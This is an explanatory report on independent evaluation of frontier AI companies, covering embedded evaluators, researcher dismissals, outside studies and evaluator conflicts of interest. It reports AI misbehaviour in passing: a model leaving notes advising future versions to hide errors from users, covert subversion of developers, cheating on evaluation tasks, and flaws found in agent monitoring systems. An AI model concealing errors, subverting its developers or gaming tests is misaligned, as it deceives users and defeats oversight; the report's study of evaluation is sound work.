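Apollo Research will station six people at OpenAI for four months to study subversion, here meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. OpenAI had already seen similar behaviour during training, when GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

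Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For this, Apollo gets relevant training code and data, along with records of reinforcement learning runs that include the model's reasoning and rewards. It can also query intermediate checkpoints.

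Evaluators can learn things from training records that they can't learn by testing a finished model. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that has studied whether models resist being shut down. A model may do well on a shutdown test because it is safe or because its developer trained it to do well on that test, and only someone who can see the training data can tell which.

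Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

METR has a different assignment at OpenAI. It will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the company's announcement at length.

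Transluce will examine the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after a model's main training, and look for gaps and possible improvements. This work is more a review of methods than a test of a model. Its value will depend on whether Transluce can say publicly which gaps OpenAI has not fixed.

Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to OpenAI to analyse models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Helping OpenAI debug its training may well make its models safer, but Goodfire would be an independent check only if it assessed what OpenAI tells the public.

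### Approved contacts and attestations

Apollo's team can speak only to employees on a list that OpenAI has approved, though the team can propose additions. If someone who isn't on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to people only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal confirmation that the fact is true. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in September. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and report it if it finds one. If it doesn't have the right records, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers what the engineer said.

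There are sensible reasons for such a rule, since employees can be wrong and a formal company statement is better evidence than an office conversation. But the rule would have affected useful findings in the past. Under Apollo's terms, what OpenAI researchers told the Hugging Face investigators about earlier improvised message boards would have needed an attestation or independent proof. If the company refused to attest, readers would know that something was missing but not whether it was trivial or alarming.

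The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. Both teams have six people. Apollo has described its terms in more detail than OpenAI's other assessors have.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's September commitment | Four months |
| Systems visible | Internal tools comparable to those of the risk-assessment teams, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Code, training data and results, checkpoints and monitoring relevant to four agreed claims |
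| Contact with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague | Approved employees only; Apollo can propose others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Veto | None | None over conclusions, but information from staff needs an attestation or independent proof |
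| Disputes | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions |

### Altman's pledge

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She found it hard to call someone an "employee" if they have no Slack access and can discuss company matters only with colleagues on an approved list.

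The published terms support her. An employee who assesses risks at OpenAI can presumably ask any colleague a question, read old discussions, and follow a problem from one model to the next. Apollo's staff can do none of these things freely. Apollo says that a truly independent assessment requires the same access an employee has, and it calls the pilot a first step towards broader rights.

The difference between the companies is especially clear in METR's work, because METR evaluates both. It can investigate Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices in general, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run. Doubts about METR's competence can hardly explain the narrower scope, since OpenAI had already let METR's staff investigate the Hugging Face attack.

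OpenAI's programme does have some advantages. It gives four organisations with different skills a place inside the company, while Anthropic has only one in its highest tier. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, and the list of training records that Apollo will receive supports her claim. The terms are also better than they were in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. This deep access is valuable, but it covers only a few subjects, so it is not the employee-like access Altman promised.

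OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The industry has indeed not agreed on a standard, but OpenAI didn't need one to let assessors read Slack, and by November it had several sources to draw on. Charnock and colleagues had published detailed recommendations, the AI Evaluator Forum had set out minimum conditions, and Anthropic had announced its own terms a month earlier. In October, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

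The promise to deepen access is harder to judge. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so the November terms show only that Altman has not yet kept his pledge. Mowshowitz finds it worrying that OpenAI did not mention the pledge and instead tied the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. The accord calls for independent assessments but not for employee-like access, so OpenAI could satisfy it while giving evaluators much less.

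### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About six weeks before OpenAI announced its programme, it fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote on X that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was that he had warned that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

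Balesni gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), saying OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that employees would now expect to lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups, though she did not describe the same conversation.

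OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that but has not explained how.

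Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. The researchers have described what OpenAI told them, but they may not know everything its investigation found. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little, but without more detail, outsiders can't tell a serious breach from an ordinary conversation with an evaluator. Balesni has publicly invited the company to send him and his colleagues its specific concerns in writing.

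Charnock and colleagues had warned in September that employees might censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators can't see. Even if OpenAI had a good reason to fire Korbak, an employee who doesn't know what he did wrong has a good reason to be careful. In a letter to the company's safety leadership, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". They also urged it to keep its commitment to embedded evaluators. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with their recommendations.

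The list of approved contacts partly meets that request, because employees on it know that they may talk to Apollo. Employees who aren't on it are the most likely to know about a problem that OpenAI didn't expect the assessors to ask about, but the rules probably make silence the safer choice for them.

### Bank examiners and a team of six

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The reasoning is similar. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does and may take risks that endanger the public, so someone who answers to the public should be on site. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

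But bank examiners work inside banks because the law requires it. A bank can't choose a friendlier examiner, limit the visit to four months or end the arrangement after a bad report. Anthropic chose METR and invited it in. Examiners also work under rules that protect their independence. In the United States, for a year after supervising a bank, certain senior examiners can't accept paid work from it. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect.

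Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, and to leave important things unexamined. John Strand, another security specialist quoted there, welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

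Headcount alone is a poor measure of oversight, though Krell is right that six people can't examine everything. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations as few as two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant. They can manage partly because a plant changes slowly and inspectors know in advance what a safe one looks like. Neither is true of an AI company. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to delegate most of their reading to AI agents, even though they were examining a single incident.

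A small team can do a lot if it chooses its own questions. If METR finds that a monitor fails, that finding holds no matter how much of the company the team hasn't examined. Staff who don't know where the team will look next also have a reason to keep everything in order. But if METR finds nothing wrong, readers need to know how much it examined before they can treat the result as reassuring, so a detailed report should list what the team did not have time to check.

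### First published results

The first findings from inside the two companies came from trial exercises in 2026. METR, joined by Redwood Research at OpenAI, found previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that monitor internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Continuous assessment would make that kind of follow-up easier.

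METR published its findings on automated research at Anthropic on 5 November, three weeks after the company announced the embedded team. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, so it is hard to say how much the new access contributed. METR could publish its uncomfortable conclusion about the early warning threshold but little of its most informative evidence, which shows how much can be redacted even when the company has no veto.

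Apollo plans two reports on OpenAI, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. It did not announce a start date. Even if its team began on the day of the announcement, the four months would run until mid-March 2027.

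## Academic and other outside research on released models

Apollo needed an agreement with OpenAI before it could read any training records. A researcher studying a released model needs only an account, or a download if the developer has published the weights. University groups and small nonprofits can therefore run the same test on rival companies' models, but these groups see much less than an embedded evaluator does.

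Developers can't anticipate every problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A toxicologist or a fraud investigator may think of a misuse that nobody at the company has considered, and can try it on the public model the same day if the terms of use allow it.

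### What researchers can see

Researchers who use a public interface have less access than even the lowest level in Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy. They can't test unreleased models or switch off filters. When a model declines a dangerous request, they often can't tell whether it lacks the ability, has learned to refuse, or would have answered if a classifier had not intervened. Companies also commonly show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, which may leave out the passage where a model recognises that it is being tested.

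Companies sometimes limit a released model's ability to do what researchers want to measure. For example, Anthropic limited the ability of Fable 5, one of its strongest models, to do frontier AI research. A test of the public version would therefore probably understate what the model could do without those limits.

Researchers may not know which model they are testing, because a company can change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without changing the product's name. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 randomly chosen harmful prompts one month and 70 of another 100 the next. If nothing had changed, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the company had changed anything. They can record dates, request a fixed version where the company offers one, and repeat a standard set of prompts. But if the company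 retires that version, nobody else can check the result.

Downloadable weights remove several of these obstacles.

| Task | Public interface | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Compare refusals and abilities across models | Yes | Yes |
| Remove safeguards | No | Often, by retraining the model |
| Read the full chain of thought | Rarely | Yes, if the model writes one |
| Examine internal states | No | Yes |
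| Repeat a test later on exactly the same model | Only if the company keeps that version available | Yes |
| Study models that only the company's staff use | No | No |

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for hidden backdoors in its gradients, edit its activations to see how its behaviour changes, or measure how much retraining weakens its safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe these methods and complain that black-box testing mostly amounts to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". However, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their flagship models, and a finding about an open model may not hold for a closed one.

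The complaint is also too broad. Some of the most informative outside studies measure what people can do with a model, or what it can produce over several days, without examining its internals.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Models now outscore experts on some written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

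Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used no dangerous pathogen. Participants received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory methods. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

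Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the gap is no evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% compared with 62.5%). Since Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, this is suggestive but not strong evidence.

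The AI group also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. After pooling results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

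Too few people finished for the trial to narrow this down. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't establish that there was no difference.

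Outside forecasters had also expected better results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong's team, forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI, so part of their error was underestimating how hard laboratory work is.

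Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all treat AI-assisted biological attacks as an important emerging risk. The trial weakens one argument for that view, that a model which beats experts on written tests will make a beginner competent in the laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text. AI seems to help much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed those with only the internet, and even experts, on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity.

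But the trial doesn't show that the companies' concern is misplaced. It tested beginners who worked alone, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist or a team. Models and people's skill at using them have also changed since mid-2025. The trial also doesn't show whether the companies' safeguards work, because the models ran without safety classifiers. That made it a better test of what the models could contribute, but ordinary customers usually can't get the models without those classifiers.

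### Who paid for the trial

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, funded the trial along with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Staff from six technology companies, including the three whose models participants used, helped design and run it. The companies had an interest in the result, since evidence that AI gives novices little help could reduce pressure for expensive safeguards.

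To guard against bias, Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before participants started, had an independent statistician assign the groups, and finished their analysis plan before learning who was in which group. They consulted the funders on aspects of the design but gave them no authority over it. These measures make it hard to see how a funder could have biased the main result.

The funders had more influence over whether the public would see it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* that release of the results would depend on a review by an "independent advisory board". One of the board's ten members represented the Forum and another represented Sentinel Bio. There are good security reasons to review such work before publication, but a board that includes two of the funders isn't fully independent of them. Since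 the Forum had announced the trial and the researchers had registered it, outsiders would at least have noticed if the results had never appeared.

### Two unpublished papers and an AI researcher

Developers also say that their models are speeding up AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this claim with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of a good research paper that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. The paper's own authors, who had already spent months on the question, then graded the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

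The team, led from Princeton University, used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about measuring and controlling a language model's "persona" by changing its weights. The other was about how to warn when a model that analyses tables of data is losing accuracy because the incoming data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for calling AI models, rented processors for experiments and full web access.

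The graders rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1, though they thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The team intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

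The agents failed mainly because they gave up on good ideas too early and persisted with bad ones. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it was asked to design could not work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents repeatedly asked other AI systems for reviews, which identified many of the problems the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

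To check that the model or its software wasn't to blame, the team gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own Codex harness. It found a more realistic dataset but made many of the same mistakes. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left for scaling up the best one or writing the paper.

None of the runs showed significant cheating, although METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often on METR's own tasks. Opus 4.8 dropped attractive claims when its experiments didn't support them. One possible reason for the difference is that METR's tasks had automated scorers to exploit, while a research paper has no hidden answer to find.

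### How far the study counts against the companies' claims

Two failures in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%, so the scores alone are weak evidence. The detailed logs are better evidence because the same mistakes recurred across both questions and both models. But two questions can't represent all of AI research, and much of the work inside a company may be more routine.

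The grading was not blind either. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. They had also co-written the evaluation, and one member of its core team had co-written one of the original papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Twelve collaborators surveyed in advance gave a median 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. The team released the graders' reviews of both papers, so readers who suspect bias can examine the reasons for the scores. It also released detailed logs for the persona question, but withheld the logs and the agent's paper for the alarm question because the original paper on that question was not yet public.

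The study supports Anthropic's February conclusion that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, since a later model in the same series couldn't do so in the study. But the agents did the engineering and failed at choosing a direction, and METR had warned that models like that could still greatly speed up a company's research.

Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI Builds Itself* cited Claude's rising success rate on "open-ended" coding sessions as evidence of progress towards self-improvement. A language model judged whether the sessions succeeded, and Kirgis and colleagues give reason to doubt that measure. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents' own AI reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that experts rejected outright. If AI judges overrate coding sessions in the same way, Anthropic's success rate is too high, though the trend could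 still be real.

OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. The study's findings are consistent with this claim, because the training could have been mostly engineering with a clear target. But the study notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card never mentions the episode, which makes the claim hard for outsiders to examine. OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the study, so the study's results do not show the limits of current models.

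METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but the Princeton team couldn't make such an estimate from outside a company. However, anyone can read the graders' objections to the agents' papers, whereas Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence.

### Terms of use and safe harbours

Researchers may not need permission to open an account, but using it to test safety can still break a company's rules. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported that leading companies' terms prohibited much of this work. For example, researchers were not allowed to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (use crafted prompts to get around their safeguards), even to assess threats to national security. Companies could suspend the accounts of researchers who broke these terms or take legal action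 against them.

The brief also says that companies often suspended researchers who reported flaws. Losing an account halfway through a study can mean losing access to the model, since a closed model's public service can't be used without one. The threat of suspension can also push researchers towards tests that carry no risk, such as asking a model to summarise a news article, and away from tests that might end the project, such as checking whether it will help plan an attack.

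A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a model in good faith under stated rules. Many software companies make such promises to people who look for security holes, and the US Department of Justice has its own safeguards for good-faith security research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to extend similar protection to research on safety and trustworthiness. Eight months earlier, several companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities.

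The best argument against a broad safe harbour is that a company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker. Both send prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, and a criminal who gets caught could claim to have been doing research. This justifies conditions such as registering in advance, limiting how much dangerous material a test produces, and reporting flaws privately before publishing them. A ban on the research isn't justified, because determined attackers will ignore it and university researchers probably won't.

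The Stanford researchers reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered researchers comprehensive protection. Some rewarded people for finding security flaws, but those rewards don't protect someone who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The findings date from February 2025, and companies can change their terms, so researchers need to check the current rules before they start. The Stanford researchers do this kind of work themselves and would benefit from a safe harbour, but that doesn't make the terms they describe any less restrictive.

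Researchers would still have to pay for their work even under a generous safe harbour. Offering 50 agents the same credit as the two in the Princeton study would cost up to $150,000, not counting processors or the days experts spend grading each paper. The biology trial needed a fully equipped laboratory and paid participants for eight weeks. Companies can help with free credit, as OpenAI did for the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but researchers who can't afford to work without it lose some independence.

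### Anthropic's usage-data pilot

A researcher with an account can see only their own conversations with a model, while the developer can analyse millions of other people's. Companies publish reports based on this data, but Anka Reuel of Stanford told Eileen Guo, for the MIT Technology Review article *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyses real conversations with AI to provide such a source.

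Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, the company's chatbot service, while METR studied Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

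The teams wrote questions, such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?", and Claude answered each one for every conversation in the sample. For open-ended questions, Anthropic's software grouped similar answers and Claude described each group. The teams received the description and number of conversations for each group that had enough conversations and users, but they did not see any of the conversations.

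This design protects privacy but makes mistakes hard to catch. Claude must answer every question, so it will find a fault in an ordinary conversation if researchers ask what went wrong and don't allow the answer "nothing". Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude's descriptions can also exaggerate, such as by calling agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". The teams could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic's own researchers can refine a question over several weeks, whereas the outside teams had to settle theirs before the full run.

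The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations involved people delegating tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Oxford's early results linked Claude's behaviour to people's reactions. For example, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, but the results can't show whether one caused the other. METR's preliminary analysis suggested that newer models save programmers more time, based on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI. METR found that such estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study, which supports using them but doesn't rule out a consistent overestimate. Oxford and METR had not finished their write-ups when Anthropic announced these results in August.

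Anthropic could review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that might help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. It otherwise had no say over the findings, and the agreements explicitly let the teams publish inconvenient results. Of the four grounds, accuracy is the one a company could most easily misuse to dispute a conclusion it disliked. Anthropic says it used the accuracy ground only to request corrections to how the teams described its methods.

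The company also decided which data to hand over. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, covering roughly 3% to 4% of conversations, and told the teams why. It withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. The decision may well have been right, but Oxford couldn't check it against the conversations.

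The redactions matter more than their small share suggests, because Anthropic left in most descriptions of misuse but removed those that explained how people got around its safeguards. Publishing such methods could help attackers, but they are also the best evidence of how the safeguards fail. Even without redactions, rare misuse would be hard to see. If one conversation in 100,000 involved planning a serious attack, a sample of 250,000 would contain two or three, and the software would either drop such a small group or merge it into a broader one.

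For the pilot, Anthropic chose three teams it already knew, and it paid for the analysis. It also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the results, without success. The company says the pilot was slow and expensive to run. It is working out whether it can expand the programme and has invited other researchers to express interest. The pilot gave outsiders a much larger sample than they could have collected themselves, but the sample came only from individual users' accounts, not from business or API customers. None of the three studies covered the internal agents at the centre of Anthropic's risk reports.

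## Who pays, chooses and regulates the evaluators

Developers have power over most outside work on unreleased models, similar to Anthropic's control over its usage-data pilot, because they decide who gets access and often provide money or computing credit. An evaluator that depends on a developer may still report honestly. Showing that this dependence biased a finding would require evidence that the evaluator softened or dropped the finding because of it, or that evaluators with the same dependence reported fewer problems than evaluators without it who examined the same thing.

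### Seven ties between evaluators and developers

| Tie | How it could bias a finding |
|---|---|
| Fees | The evaluator loses income if the developer doesn't hire it again |
| Free model access | The evaluator's other research suffers if the developer withdraws the credit |
| Investment | A developer that owns part of the evaluator can influence it, and an evaluator that owns part of a developer profits from good news |
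| Other business | A harsh report could cost another department a larger contract |
| Shared donors | The evaluator may hesitate to publish something that harms a donor's investment in the developer |
| Former colleagues and friends | Staff may trust people they know too readily, or hold a grudge against a company they left |
| Hope of a renewed invitation | The evaluator may tone down criticism so that the developer lets it in next time |

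The best evidence that companies influence evaluators' work concerns the evaluators' hope of being invited back, which involves no payment. METR says its need for good relationships with companies influenced its Frontier Risk Report, including the decision to let companies withdraw silently. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research also edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback. Nothing public suggests that either organisation changed a conclusion to please a company, though evaluators can only disclose the influences they notice.

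The public evidence on the other six ties mostly shows that they exist. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" The worry is reasonable, but nobody seems to have compared paid and unpaid evaluators' findings on the same AI models.

An evaluator also depends less on any one developer when it can work for others. Reuters reported that one proposal in the talks over on-site evaluation would have barred evaluators stationed at one company from working at another at the same time. This would have protected trade secrets, but an evaluator with only one host has more to lose from a bad relationship than one with several. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

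### How the main evaluators are funded

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. In all of 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to CNBC, which cited METR's latest tax filing. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, but METR is clearly in a much stronger position than before to turn down a developer's money.

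METR already does so, and it also refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. In an earlier forum post, its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR was open to donations from these employees if it excluded senior decision-makers and got less than half its funding this way. The companies still give METR free access to their models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

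METR's donors include foundations such as Pew and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

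Some of the ties between evaluators and AI companies are personal. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against the risk of bias. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with company staff during their careers.

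Sacks is right that the ties exist, but he would need to point to a finding they changed. METR has publicly rejected one of Anthropic's safety arguments, which is hard to reconcile with simple favouritism. Donors could also bias an evaluator toward finding danger, since many of them fund this work because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic. But METR has repeatedly agreed that current risks are low, which counts against that bias too.

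Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay and that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay market rates. It refuses work where the pay depends on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investment from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation. These rules are sensible, but Apollo still has the same incentive as any paid supplier to keep its customers.

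Transluce is a nonprofit, but nonprofits can also charge fees, so that status alone is little evidence of its independence. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Transluce therefore helps set the standards for its own field, as often happens in a young profession.

Goodfire, a for-profit company, announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors. It now analyses OpenAI's models during training, so one of OpenAI's main competitors has had a stake in a company with access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive work. It isn't obvious which way this would bias Goodfire, if at all. Goodfire might want to please OpenAI, which gives it access, but Anthropic could gain from criticism of OpenAI.

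### Accenture's two jobs at Anthropic

Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the consulting firm in December 2025 and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Nine months later, Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays directly for that work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

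The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions, published in September as an open letter, seem to rule this out. According to AFP, the letter says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or do "other significant commercial business" with them, and that an evaluator's pay should never depend on its findings. There is room to argue about what counts as "significant", but it's hard to see how a joint business group wouldn't. Goodfire's position is less clear because the ownership condition might not cover a minority stake.

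Accenture's revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it could easily afford to lose an evaluation contract. It would lose more if Anthropic stopped treating it as a preferred partner for selling Claude to businesses. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too, but it would have a similar conflict of interest if it evaluated OpenAI. It had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

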